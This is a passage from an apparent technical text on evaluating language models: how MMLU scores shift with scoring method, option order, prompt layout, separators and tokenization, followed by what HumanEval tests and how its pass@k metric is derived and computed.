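Chandak and colleagues first tested answer matching on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems for which software can check written answers reliably. They used Scott's π to measure how closely each scoring method agreed with the software, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A matcher with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97, compared with 0.26 for ordinary multiple choice and 0.07 for cloze scoring.

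The reference answer makes a large difference. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, reached 0.98 as a matcher but only 0.72 when judging the replies without the reference. On MMLU-Pro and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, recent matchers agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other.

The low figure for multiple choice, 0.26, mostly reflects the difference between recognising an answer and producing one. The tests compared multiple-choice results with whether the model could produce the answer unaided, and in about 85% of the disagreements it picked the right option but could not produce the answer. This does not mean that multiple choice marks answers wrongly. However, evaluators who want to know how a model will answer users' questions have a good reason to switch from it.

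Averaged over 17 models, answer matching cost no more than multiple choice with written replies, and it cost less with some matchers. The models wrote longer replies when they saw options. They often solved the problem first, then went through the options if their result matched none of them.

But many MMLU-style questions, such as those that begin "Which of the following", make no sense without their options. The team removed questions that were too vague or had several possible answers, which cut its datasets by more than half and left a larger share of science and mathematics. It also did not test whether a model could raise its score by giving a vague answer or several answers at once. A score from answer matching is therefore not an MMLU score in the usual sense and should not appear in the same column as one.

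### Why LLaMA's scores did not reproduce

In 2023, users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that LLaMA, a family of models from Meta, scored far lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face ran eight models through three harnesses to find out why. The original MMLU code used letter scoring. In HELM, the model wrote a letter. The leaderboard used lm-eval, which at that time used a form of hybrid scoring that compared the probabilities of whole answer lines, including the letter, such as "B. The tilt of its axis".

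| Model | Original code | HELM | lm-eval, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| RedPajama-7B | 26.9% | 27.5% | 34.0% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

LLaMA-65B scored almost 15 points lower with lm-eval than with the original code, and Falcon-40B ranked first instead. The weakest models scored 7 to 10 points higher. Together, these changes shrank the gap between the best and worst of the eight models from 38 points to 19.

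The prompts also differed; for example, lm-eval left out the line naming the subject and added the word "Choices". The original code and HELM used slightly different prompts from each other too, yet their scores were never more than 2.4 points apart. Most of the gap for LLaMA-65B therefore probably came from comparing whole answers instead of letters.

Hugging Face considered choosing the method with the highest average score, on the grounds that it would bring out the most ability. It said this was the original letter scoring, although its own figures put HELM's method slightly ahead, at 42.6% against 42.3%. It also worried that letter scoring helps weak models by ruling out every reply except the answer letters. lm-eval's contributors then changed their MMLU code to match the original, and Hugging Face began recalculating the leaderboard. That made new scores comparable with published ones,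 which is a good practical reason to prefer a method even if it isn't the best in principle.

### How far the rankings move

Alzahrani and colleagues ran a more controlled test, using lm-eval throughout to compare 11 models on MMLU in more than 22 settings. Their baseline was letter scoring without examples. They then changed the order and labels of the options, the prompt and scoring method, and the content of the few-shot examples. They repeated some of the tests on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions.

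Here are the scores of seven of the models under three scoring methods, with each model's rank among all 11 in brackets.

| Model | Letter | Hybrid | Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B | 73.4% (1) | 59.5% (1) | 49.3% (1) |
| Llama-2-70b | 65.4% (2) | 55.1% (2) | 48.7% (2) |
| Yi-6B | 61.1% (3) | 44.9% (4) | 42.4% (8) |
| Mistral-7B | 59.6% (5) | 42.9% (6) | 45.7% (4) |
| phi-2 | 54.5% (6) | 38.5% (9) | 40.7% (10) |
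| Llama-2-13b | 52.1% (9) | 43.9% (5) | 44.1% (5) |
| Llama-2-7b | 41.8% (11) | 37.8% (10) | 40.8% (9) |

The top two models stayed in place, but the middle of the table changed a good deal. Of the 55 possible pairs among the eleven models, moving from letter to hybrid scoring reversed the order of 8, and moving to cloze scoring reversed 13.

The paper's definition of its agreement scale makes the disagreement seem larger than it is. The paper reports agreement of 0.709 for hybrid scoring and 0.527 for cloze scoring, and defines 0 as a complete reversal. But the published accuracies produce those values only on the usual scale of Kendall's τ, a measure of rank agreement, where −1 means a complete reversal and 0 means no relationship.

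The paper's best-known result, a shift of eight places, comes from moving every correct answer to position B. Llama-2-7b-chat rose from 46.4% to 69.4% and from tenth place to second. With every correct answer at D, it fell to 28.2%. In the same table, Llama-2-7b moved even further, from last place to first with 66.4%, when every correct answer was at A. These results are good evidence that some models favour certain letters or positions, but no real leaderboard puts every correct answer in one position, since a program that always chose that letter would score 100%.

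More realistic changes had smaller effects. Shuffling whole option lines, letters included, lowered every model's score by between 1.3 and 9.7 points, but only 3 of the 55 model pairs changed order. Shuffling the answers while keeping the letters in place moved Yi-6B from third to ninth, but that test used only 300 questions, so each score had a standard error of almost 3 points. Replacing the letters with rare symbols lowered phi-2's score by 24.6 points and Llama-2-70b's by only 2.8. Removing the subject name or writing "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:" changed zero-shot scores by at most 1.4 points.

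The team also put the test question itself among the examples. The models could copy the answer shown there if it was correct, but a wrong answer misled all of them. In another test, every few-shot example had the same answer letter, and the paper reports losses of 12 to 28 points. This seems faulty, because it compares scores on three hard subjects with a baseline for all 57. Compared with the baseline for the same three subjects, the changes range from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 2.

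Alzahrani and colleagues recommend hybrid scoring because it reduces models' preference for particular letters, though they accept that it is still not fully robust. The standard deviation of accuracy across the four answer positions fell from 16.1 points to 3.5 for Llama-2-7b-chat, but rose slightly for Yi-6B and Mistral-7B. All 11 models lost between 4 and 17 points of accuracy. Hybrid scoring looks more useful as a second measurement for models with a strong letter preference than as a general replacement.

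### Letter scoring at the wrong position

All the methods so far give a meaningful result if the harness applies them properly. The one score that isn't meaningful is the 21.1% in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, where the harness looked for the letter at the first position of a chat reply. The same Qwen3-14B model scored 75–77% by other methods.

Suppose the model gives "The" a probability of 95% at this position, while A, B, C and D together get 0.01%. The harness compares only the four letters and picks the most probable one. It always gets an answer, even though the model was about to write a sentence and the tiny differences between the letters may have little to do with the question.

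The size of the effect varies between models. Scores from written answers and from letter probabilities behind a chat template differed by 12.6 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 on Mistral-7B. The plan for these two tests called for 500 questions, so the Mistral gap amounts to about eight questions and could be chance. The book does not establish why the gaps differ, but it suggests several possible reasons, including where each template places the answer and how each tokenizer treats the letters. Evaluators have no standard correction to add to a faulty score.

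Guo and colleagues studied a similar failure. They quoted a multiple-choice question in the prompt, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, then asked the model to predict how many of 100 readers would answer correctly, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Qwen3-4B's most probable first token was an answer letter on 63 of 64 questions. The five permitted numbers had a median total probability of about 3 in 10¹⁵, but the scorer rescaled them and reported a prediction every time.

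Across three Qwen3 models, these predictions were no better than chance at separating questions a reader model got right from those it got wrong. The researchers then began the model's reply for it with the words "Out of 100 such readers, about". The median total probability of the permitted numbers rose above 99%, and the predictions became somewhat informative. Their AUC rose from 0.49 to 0.62 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation).

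A score can still be useful when the total probability is low. In another of their tests, the models judged whether a proposed MMLU answer was true. "True" and "False" together had almost no probability at the scored position, but comparing the two gave an AUC of 0.66, while using the probability of "True" alone gave 0.50. Something similar may explain why Llama and Mistral lost less than Qwen did.

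### Checking a few questions by hand

Twenty questions are enough to catch a failure as large as Qwen's. A model with a true accuracy of 77% should get about 15 right, but it will score only about four or five if the harness reads the wrong position. The evaluator can run the questions with both letter scoring and written replies and compare the chosen letters.

If they don't, the next step is to print the end of the full prompt, the five most probable next tokens and the combined probability of the four letters. If that combined probability is usually below 50%, the warning level Guo and colleagues use, or the most probable token is something like "The", the harness is probably reading the wrong position. A missing space at the end of the template can also cause either result. Mistral and Falcon often produced a bare space or a line break first. The evaluator should also confirm that the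 options begin with different tokens, because with Phi-3 all five permitted numbers began with the same token.

The usual fix is to start the assistant's turn with words such as "The answer is", so that a letter is likely to come next. lm-eval has a setting for this. The checks then need to be repeated, because the added words can change how the tokenizer splits the options.

Probabilities alone will not expose every problem. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports that the first-token probabilities of instruction-tuned models often don't match their written answers. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C". This reply would pass a check on the letters' combined probability because its first token, "A", is a valid option letter. But "A" is an English article here,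 so the evaluator has to read the rest of the reply to find the model's answer.

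## Writing the MMLU prompt: option order, examples and layout

An evaluator can write most parts of an MMLU prompt in more than one way without changing what the question asks. The standard prompt looks like this:

```
The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about astronomy.

(five solved astronomy questions, each ending in "Answer:" and a letter)

What causes the seasons on Earth?
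A. Its changing distance from the Sun
B. The tilt of its axis
C. Sunspots
D. The gravity of the Moon
Answer:
```

Some changes to it barely affect the score, while others have moved it by more than 15 points.

### Option order

In *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024) tested ten open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They left the letters A to D in place and shuffled the answer texts beside them, so the correct letter changed with the position of the correct text. They made two shuffled copies of MMLU and ran them with the original MMLU code and five examples.

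Their metric counts a question only if the model answers it correctly in both the original and the shuffled order:

*S* = (1/2) Σⱼ (1/*N*) Σᵢ *V*₀ᵢ *V*ⱼᵢ

Here *N* is the number of questions, *V*₀ᵢ is 1 if the model gets question *i* right in the original order and 0 if not, and *V*ⱼᵢ is the same for shuffled copy *j*. A model that has learned the answer should pick it in any position, but a lucky guess will often fail when the options are shuffled.

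All ten models scored lower on this metric than on ordinary MMLU, with relative drops of 6.2% to 27.2%. But a model cannot score higher on this metric than on ordinary MMLU, because the metric never counts a question that the model got wrong in the original order. Even a model with identical accuracy on all three copies would show a drop if it got different questions right each time.

If a question counts only when the model answers it correctly in both option orders, guessing should lower the score by a quarter of the model's error rate. Suppose a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses evenly among the four options on the rest. Its accuracy in one order is *a* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A guess is right in both orders one time in 16, so the share of questions it gets right in both is *S* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/16. The difference, *a* − *S*, equals (1 − *a*)/4.

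| Model | Original order | Correct in both orders | Loss in points | Loss expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B Instruct | 80.3% | 75.3% | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Llama-3-70B | 78.9% | 72.4% | 6.5 | 5.3 |
| Yi-34B | 75.8% | 67.7% | 8.1 | 6.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B Instruct | 70.6% | 60.7% | 9.9 | 7.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 70.4% | 60.9% | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| Llama-2-70B | 69.0% | 58.8% | 10.2 | 7.8 |
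| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 66.4% | 58.0% | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 59.3% | 46.5% | 12.8 | 10.2 |
| Falcon-40B Instruct | 54.7% | 39.8% | 14.9 | 11.3 |
| Gemma-7B Instruct | 51.7% | 38.0% | 13.7 | 12.1 |

Real models don't guess this neatly, since they often favour one answer text for poor reasons and choose it in any order. Still, guessing alone would produce at least about three-quarters of every loss in the table, and nearly all of it for two of the Llama-3 models. The metric therefore mostly corrects for lucky guesses, which is one of the purposes Gupta and colleagues give for it. It is much weaker evidence that a different order lowers accuracy. The ranking also hardly changes, as only the two Mixtral models swap places, and they are 0.2 points apart.

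Measuring ordinary accuracy after shuffling is a more direct test, and the results are mixed. In *Mind the Gap*, Llama 3.1 8B scored 63.9% in the original order and averaged 63.4% over other orders. But every model lost accuracy when Alzahrani and colleagues shuffled the option lines.

The losses on Gupta and colleagues' metric were largest in problem-solving subjects such as high-school mathematics, where Gemma-7B fell from 38.9% to 22.2%. A high error rate would again produce most of that drop. The team also suggests that shuffling lowers scores because it breaks up logical sequences such as 0, 1, 2, 3, which it found in more than 95% of the original questions. Guides to writing exams for people recommend such sequences because a random order can make a question needlessly hard for weaker students. The same may be true of models, but the experiment did not compare questions with and without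 a logical sequence.

### Selection bias and averaging over orders

Selection bias is a model's tendency to choose a particular letter or position regardless of what the option says. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) identifies two causes. The main one is that the model gives certain letter tokens extra probability before taking the options' content into account. The other is a preference for certain positions in the list, which is less regular and depends on the model and the task.

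Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and chooses A for the other 40. If the correct answers to those 40 are spread evenly over the four letters, A is right for ten of them and the model scores 70%. With the same knowledge, it would score 80% if A were right for 20 of them and 60% if A were right for none. A model that knew the same 60 answers and guessed evenly among the letters would also score 70% on average, so a balanced answer key keeps a bias toward A from raising the total score but doesn't reveal the bias.

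The usual remedy is to ask each question with its options in several orders and average the probabilities for each answer text. *RAVEN* (2023), a paper on a model that consults Wikipedia passages, used four orders for MMLU. Each order shifts every option by one letter, with D moving to A, so each answer text appears once beside each letter. The text with the highest average probability becomes the model's answer.

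For example, suppose that on the earlier question about the Earth's atmosphere, the model would give nitrogen 45%, oxygen 30%, carbon dioxide 15% and argon 10% if it had no selection bias. Its bias doubles the probability of whichever option is at A, and the four probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 100%.

| Gas at A | Nitrogen | Oxygen | Carbon dioxide | Argon | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
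| Oxygen (original order) | 35% | 46% | 12% | 8% | Oxygen |
| Argon | 41% | 27% | 14% | 18% | Nitrogen |
| Carbon dioxide | 39% | 26% | 26% | 9% | Nitrogen |
| Nitrogen | 62% | 21% | 10% | 7% | Nitrogen |
| Average | 44% | 30% | 15% | 10% | Nitrogen |

In the original order, the bias costs the model the question. The average comes very close to the unbiased probabilities.

This takes four times as much computing, and using all 24 possible orders would take 24 times as much. PriDe, the method proposed in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, needs little extra computing and doesn't require the correct answers. It estimates the model's general preference for each letter and separates it from the predictions. For models that don't provide probabilities, an evaluator can take a majority vote instead. Megagon Labs' *Order Matters* describes voting over ten random orders.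 Voting, or asking the model to explain itself first, raised accuracy by up to 8 points. A score obtained this way should not be compared with another model's score from a single order.

Megagon Labs also measured the gap between the best and worst accuracy that reordering could produce. GPT-4 had a gap of 13.1 points on a benchmark where its accuracy was above 90%. This is a far harsher test than shuffling the whole benchmark once, because it compares the most helpful and most harmful orders. The gap was strongly correlated with the error rate, and the researchers' explanation is that position matters when the model is unsure which of its top choices is right. This fits Gupta and colleagues' results, in which weaker models generally lost more accuracy.

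### Labels and the place of the options

*Mind the Gap* also reports how other changes to the MMLU prompt affected the results of Llama 3.1 8B, a base model. These results use letter scoring and no examples except where stated.

| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard | 63.9% |
| Labels written (A), (B), (C), (D) | 64.2% |
| Labels 1, 2, 3, 4 | 62.2% |
| Space added in the option list | 63.3% |
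| Options placed before the question | 48.0% |
| Five examples added | 65.8% |

Familiar labels made little difference, unlike the rare symbols that cost phi-2 so much in Alzahrani and colleagues' tests.

Putting the options before the question lowered the score by about 16 points, far more than any other change. This is probably because a model of this kind processes text from left to right, so it processes each option before the question. The layout is also probably rare in training data. Both layouts contain the same information, but evaluators have no good reason to put the options first unless they are testing robustness.

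### The few-shot examples

In the test described earlier, five examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by only 1.9 points and slightly lowered Qwen3-14B's. GPT-3 had gained about six points from five examples. Many recent models probably need less help to recognise a multiple-choice question.

The order of the examples can matter much more than their number. *Inference for Reasoning Models* reports a 2026 test in which Qwen3-8B answered the same 1,000 MMLU questions five times, with the same five examples in the prompt but in a different order each time.

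| Order of the examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 (source order) | 35.8% |
| 4, 3, 2, 5, 1 | 48.0% |
| 4, 5, 1, 2, 3 | 51.0% |
| 5, 3, 4, 1, 2 | 68.9% |
| 5, 2, 4, 1, 3 | 69.8% |

The scores range over 34 points. The choice of questions can't explain this, because all five runs used the same ones and each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Orders that began with the same example had similar scores. This would be worth following up, but with only five runs it could easily be a coincidence.

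The test tried only five of the 120 possible orders of the five examples, on one model, which is too few to estimate the usual effect of example order. The book says that a general claim would require more orders, repeated samples and other models. The low scores also look unusual for this model. In *Mind the Gap*, Qwen 3 8B scored 74.6% on MMLU with no examples, which is higher than any of the five scores. The test seems to have used the same examples for every question, whereas the standard prompt takes them from the question's own subject. The result is good evidence that example order can sharply lower a score in some set-ups, and a good reason to keep the order fixed when comparing models, but it doesn't show that ordinary MMLU scores are uncertain by 34 points.

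### Layout in general

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) ran the widest test of small layout changes in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They wrote a grammar, a set of rules for building prompt formats from interchangeable parts. Each field has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. The rules vary the separators, the capitalization, the spacing between fields, and the style of any option labels, such as (A) or [I]. The words, the few-shot examples and their order stay the same. For example, "Passage: … Answer: …" can become "PASSAGE:: … ANSWER:: …". These changes are much smaller than rewriting a prompt in JSON or Markdown.

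The team applied the grammar to 53 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of tasks with written instructions. Nineteen were multiple-choice and 34 were classification, and MMLU was not among them. For each task, the team drew ten formats at random and calculated the spread, the accuracy of the best format minus that of the worst.

The paper's most quoted figure is a spread of 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B on one task, but the median spread across all tasks, models and numbers of examples was 7.5 points. Most changes to a single element of a format had small effects. Accuracy moved by at least 5 points in 11% of cases when the team compared the probabilities of the valid answers, and in 24% when they required the reply to begin with the exact answer.

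In a few tasks, small changes in format had very large effects on accuracy. In a task that asks which of four kinds of stereotype a passage contains, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Guessing among four labels would normally score far above 4.3%, so with the colons the model was probably favouring a wrong label. In another task, changing the labels from [I] and [II] to [A] and [B] raised accuracy from 36.0% to 61.4%.

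A spread also depends on how many formats the evaluator tries, since each new one can only widen it. Going from 10 formats to 20 would widen the spread by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. Testing hundreds of formats on every question is expensive, so the team developed a search method called FormatSpread. It treats each format as having an unknown accuracy and describes the current estimate with a probability distribution:

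θᵢ ~ Beta(αᵢ + *S*ᵢ, βᵢ + *N*ᵢ − *S*ᵢ)

*N*ᵢ is the number of questions tried so far with format *i*, *S*ᵢ is the number answered correctly, and αᵢ and βᵢ express the starting guess. In each round, the software draws one value of θᵢ for every format and tests the format with the highest draw on another small batch of questions. It soon stops testing poor formats and gives more questions to promising ones. After half the trials, it starts looking for the worst format by testing the one with the lowest draw in each round. With 320 formats and 51,200 trials, this method came within one point of the true spread, compared with four points when the trials were divided equally among the formats.

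GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points across 320 formats, but a quarter of the tasks had spreads of at least 14.8 points, and the highest was 56.2. Sclar and colleagues also found that when one format beat another on LLaMA-2-7B, it did so on LLaMA-2-13B only 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An evaluator therefore can't solve the problem by finding the best format on one model and using it for the rest.

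### Separators and the subject line on MMLU

The largest published swings in MMLU scores come from changing the character that separates the few-shot examples. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 30 separators, including a line break and most punctuation marks. The models below are all instruction-tuned.

| Model | Lowest | Highest | With a line break | Standard deviation |
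|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7% (&) | 52.0% (line break) | 52.0% | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.1% ($) | 65.0% (!) | 52.5% | 5.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.8% (?) | 60.2% (!) | 54.0% | 6.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.2% ) | 80.2% (!) | 80.1% | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o | 33.0% (?) | 78.6% (@) | 67.1% | 8.8 |

The gaps between the best and worst separators range from 16 to 46 points, but they overstate the risk for an ordinary evaluation. Most of the 30 characters run the examples together, with only a mark such as a question mark or an ampersand between one answer and the next question, and few evaluators would format a prompt that way. The standard deviations, at 4 to 9 points, better reflect the typical variation, even within this odd set.

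The scores are also low for these models. Llama-3.1-8B reached 52.0% at best, whereas *Mind the Gap* reports 68.7% for the same instruction-tuned model with no examples. Su and colleagues put the examples and the question into a single user message in a chat template and compared letter probabilities for the open models. This setup could read the probabilities at the wrong position, which may explain some of the variation. For GPT-4o, they used a text pattern to extract answers from the replies. It scored 67.1% with an ordinary line break, about 20 points below its usual MMLU score, which suggests the pattern missed many correct answers.

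The same paper also shows that large swings are not inevitable, even in a small model. After extra training on ordinary instruction data, the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B scored between 57.0% and 58.1% across all 30 separators. Without its scores from before that training, it isn't clear whether the training removed the sensitivity or the model never had much.

Su and colleagues say that changing the separator can put any model in first place, but in their full MMLU results for the three smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B can lead only if it gets a better separator than its rivals. It never comes first when all three use the same one.

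Removing the subject's name barely changed scores in Alzahrani and colleagues' tests, but the subject line can help when the rest of the layout is unusual. Su and colleagues added a phrase naming the separator to that line, and average accuracy over the 30 separator characters rose from 39.8% to 42.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 49.7% to 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 73.7% to 76.5% for Llama-3.1-70B. (The paper's summary table swaps the first two gains.) The gap between the best and worst separators shrank substantially only for Qwen2.5-7B. When the separator was an ordinary line break, naming it raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 5.5 points but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by 2.0, so the added phrase does not reliably improve the standard prompt.

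### How a space changes the tokens

A space at the end of the prompt can change which token represents the answer letter. In Llama 3.1's vocabulary, "D" is token 35 and "D" with a space before it is token 423. If the prompt ends in "Answer:", the natural next token is 423, which includes the space. If the prompt ends with a space after the colon, that space becomes its own token and the model has to continue with token 35. The two prompts look the same on screen, but the model probably saw the second sequence less often in training.

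In *Mind the Gap*, all 15 models scored higher on MMLU when the space was joined to the letter, by between 0.1 and 2.5 points. The change moved Qwen 2.5 72B ahead of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct into first place. The 11-point maximum mentioned earlier comes from a different benchmark, HellaSwag.

A tokenizer can also merge punctuation with an option's label. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) studied multiple-choice questions about images and found that some tokenizers split "(A)" into "(A" and ")". The model then has to answer with the token "A", which does not appear in the list of options. Models with such tokenizers often scored lower on formats where this happened. Gemma-3's tokenizer kept every label separate, and Gemma-3 had the steadiest scores in the main comparison.

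These experiments change the visible text or the token scored, as well as how the text is split into tokens. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, isolated the effect of the split by keeping every character the same. For example, a model can receive "probable" as one token or as "prob" followed by "able". In OLMo-2 7B, the two versions produced different internal states and sometimes different outputs. During training, the differences shrank in most layers but grew in the last one. Training therefore leads a model to treat different splits of the same text as nearly the same.

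### Whether newer models vary less

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 doesn't show models becoming steadily less sensitive to prompt format. Qwen3-8B was among the newest models in *Mind the Gap*, yet the position of the space changed its MMLU score by 1.8 points, compared with 0.1 for the older Mistral 7B. The severe example-order result also comes from Qwen3-8B. Larger models aren't necessarily more stable either, as Llama-3.1-70B's scores varied almost as much with the separator as those of the 8-billion-parameter version.

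Rosenthal and colleagues made the most systematic comparison, though with image questions instead of MMLU. They combined four sets of labels, four ways of punctuating them and three separators into 48 formats, and rotated the options to cancel out order effects. On V*Bench, a test with high-resolution images, Qwen2.5-VL's scores varied by 9.1 points at 7 billion parameters and by 2.7 at 32 billion. Gemma-3's scores varied more in the larger version, by 5.9 points at 27 billion parameters compared with 3.9 at 4 billion. GPT-5.2-nano and GPT-5.2-mini each varied by 4.2 points.

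A variation of about four points matters only when models have close scores. GPT-5.2-mini averaged ten points more than GPT-5.2-nano and beat it in all 48 formats. The two Qwen models were three points apart on average, and the smaller one scored higher in seven formats.

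## What HumanEval tests and how pass@k is computed

A HumanEval score depends on the evaluator's choices, mainly how many programs to sample for each problem and at what temperature, although the benchmark has no option letters that could bias a model's answers. The score also can't be more reliable than the tests used to check the programs.

### The 164 problems

Each problem consists of a function signature (the function's name and inputs), a docstring that describes the task in English, a reference solution and a set of unit tests. The model receives only the signature and the docstring, which contains 2.7 example cases on average, according to *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* (2024). The tests, 7.7 per problem on average, stay out of the prompt. Here is one of the problems, with the docstring in paraphrase:

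```
def solution(lst):
    """Take a non-empty list of whole numbers and add up
    the odd values found at even positions.
    Example: [5, 8, 7, 1] gives 12
    """
```

Python counts positions from zero, so the values to add are 5 and 7. A program that counted from one would return 1 and fail. Chen and colleagues created HumanEval to test Codex, their family of code-writing models. The 12-billion-parameter Codex solved this problem on 17% of attempts. It solved an easier problem, adding 1 to every number in a list, on 90% of attempts, and a harder one, undoing a cipher that rotates characters in groups of three, on 0.5%.

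The team wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on 159 GB of Python code from GitHub, which held solutions to many existing problem sets. More than ten public repositories, for example, contained solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site that supplied part of an earlier benchmark. The new problems could not have been in Codex's training data, which the team collected in May 2020. Models trained after HumanEval's release, however, may have the problems in their training data.

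### What the problems leave out

Most of the problems are easy for an experienced programmer. Yadav, Beniwal and Singh (2024), in *PythonSaga*, asked five computer-science postgraduates to rate the difficulty of each one. By majority vote, 84.8% were easy, 14.6% were medium and one problem was hard. The raters also named the most important programming concept in each problem. Five basic concepts, including mathematics and control flow, accounted for 72.1% of the problems. The raters never chose trees, graphs, linked lists or object-oriented code.

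GPT-4 solved only 12.4% of the problems in PythonSaga, the team's own benchmark, which covers 38 concepts evenly. This score probably exaggerates the difference in difficulty. The team reworded the problems as everyday stories, and its example problem requires the program to ask the user for input and print the result, so some of the failures may come from handling input and output.

Each HumanEval problem asks for one function and describes what it should do. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can find the right place to make a change in a large codebase, use an unfamiliar library, fix someone else's bug or work out what a client wants. A model that scores well may not even do well on longer descriptions of simple tasks. Chen and colleagues built extra problems by chaining simple text operations, such as converting a string to lowercase and removing every third character.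 Each added operation cut Codex's pass rate by a factor of about two to three.

The tests also ignore every quality of a program except its output. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviews 628 studies of ways to improve the security, speed and readability of generated code. In one benchmark it cites, attacks succeeded against about half of the web back-end programs that worked correctly. In another, GPT-4's programs took on average 3.12 times as long to run as human-written ones.

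### Deriving pass@k

HumanEval's usual metric is pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* programs sampled for a problem passes all its tests, averaged over problems. The most direct way to estimate it is to sample *k* programs for each problem and check whether any passes. This estimate is correct on average, but each problem contributes either 0 or 1, so the result can vary considerably between runs.

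Chen and colleagues sample a larger number of programs, *n*, and count how many are correct, *c*. They then calculate how often a random selection of *k* programs from those *n* would include a correct one. The number of possible selections is C(*n*, *k*), the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n* when order doesn't matter. There are *n* − *c* wrong programs, so C(*n* − *c*, *k*) of the selections contain nothing but wrong ones. Dividing the second number by the first gives the chance that all *k* programs fail, and subtracting from 1 gives the chance that at least one passes:

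pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Suppose a model writes 10 programs for a problem, 3 of them are correct, and the evaluator wants pass@5. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five programs, and C(7, 5) = 21 of them contain only incorrect programs. The pass@5 estimate for this problem is 1 − 21/252 = 0.917. The harness repeats this for all 164 problems and averages the results.

Raising the failure rate to the power of k gives an inaccurate pass@k because it treats the k programs as draws with replacement, so the same wrong program could be drawn twice. If 3 of 10 programs were correct, this method would take 0.3 as the chance of success on each attempt and give 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ = 0.832 as the chance of at least one success in five attempts. The table compares the two methods.

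| Programs sampled (*n*) | Correct (*c*) | *k* | pass@k formula | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 10 | 3 | 5 | 0.917 | 0.832 |
| 200 | 60 | 5 | 0.836 | 0.832 |
| 200 | 1 | 100 | 0.500 | 0.394 |

The shortcut would be exact if the evaluator knew the model's true success rate, but 3 correct programs out of 10 only give an estimate of it. Suppose the true rate is 0.3, and the true pass@5 is therefore 0.832. The shortcut gives 0.410 for a batch of ten with one correct program and 0.969 for a batch with five, so an unlucky batch lowers the estimate far more than a lucky batch raises it. Over all possible batches, the shortcut averages 0.760, which is 7 points too low. The pass@k formula averages 0.832, so it is unbiased.

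Chen and colleagues found that some of the shortcut's error remains even when *n* is more than five times *k*. The error shrinks as *n* grows, so a team using the shortcut could raise a model's score just by sampling more programs.

The formula involves very large numbers. C(200, 100) is about 9 × 10⁵⁸, and computing such values directly can cause numerical errors. Most of the factors cancel, however, which leaves a product of *c* ordinary fractions:

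pass@k = 1 − ∏ (1 − *k*/*i*), for *i* from *n* − *c* + 1 to *n*

In the example, *i* takes the values 8, 9 and 10, and the product is 3/8 × 4/9 × 5/10 = 0.083, as before. If fewer than *k* programs are wrong, every selection of *k* includes a correct one, so pass@k is 1.

Pass@k has to be computed for each problem before averaging because problems differ so much in difficulty. Codex's pass@1 was 28.8%. If every problem had had exactly that chance of success, ten attempts would have solved 97% of them. Codex's actual pass@10 was 46.8%, because extra attempts add little on problems that it almost always or almost never solves.

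### Temperature and greedy decoding

Codex solved 70.2% of HumanEval problems when it generated 100 programs for each, according to the paper's abstract, though a results table in the same paper gives 72.3%. The same model scored 28.8% when it had only one chance per problem, instead of 100, to write a program that passed.

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, tested 26 models and found, as Chen and colleagues had, that a higher temperature works better when a model gets more attempts. For most models sampled at several temperatures, 0.2 was best for pass@1. For pass@100, 0.8 was best for the stronger models and 0.6 for several of the weakest. Using a single temperature for both metrics would therefore understate one of them. Choosing the best of several temperatures on the test problems themselves slightly overstates the score, because it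 favours lucky results.

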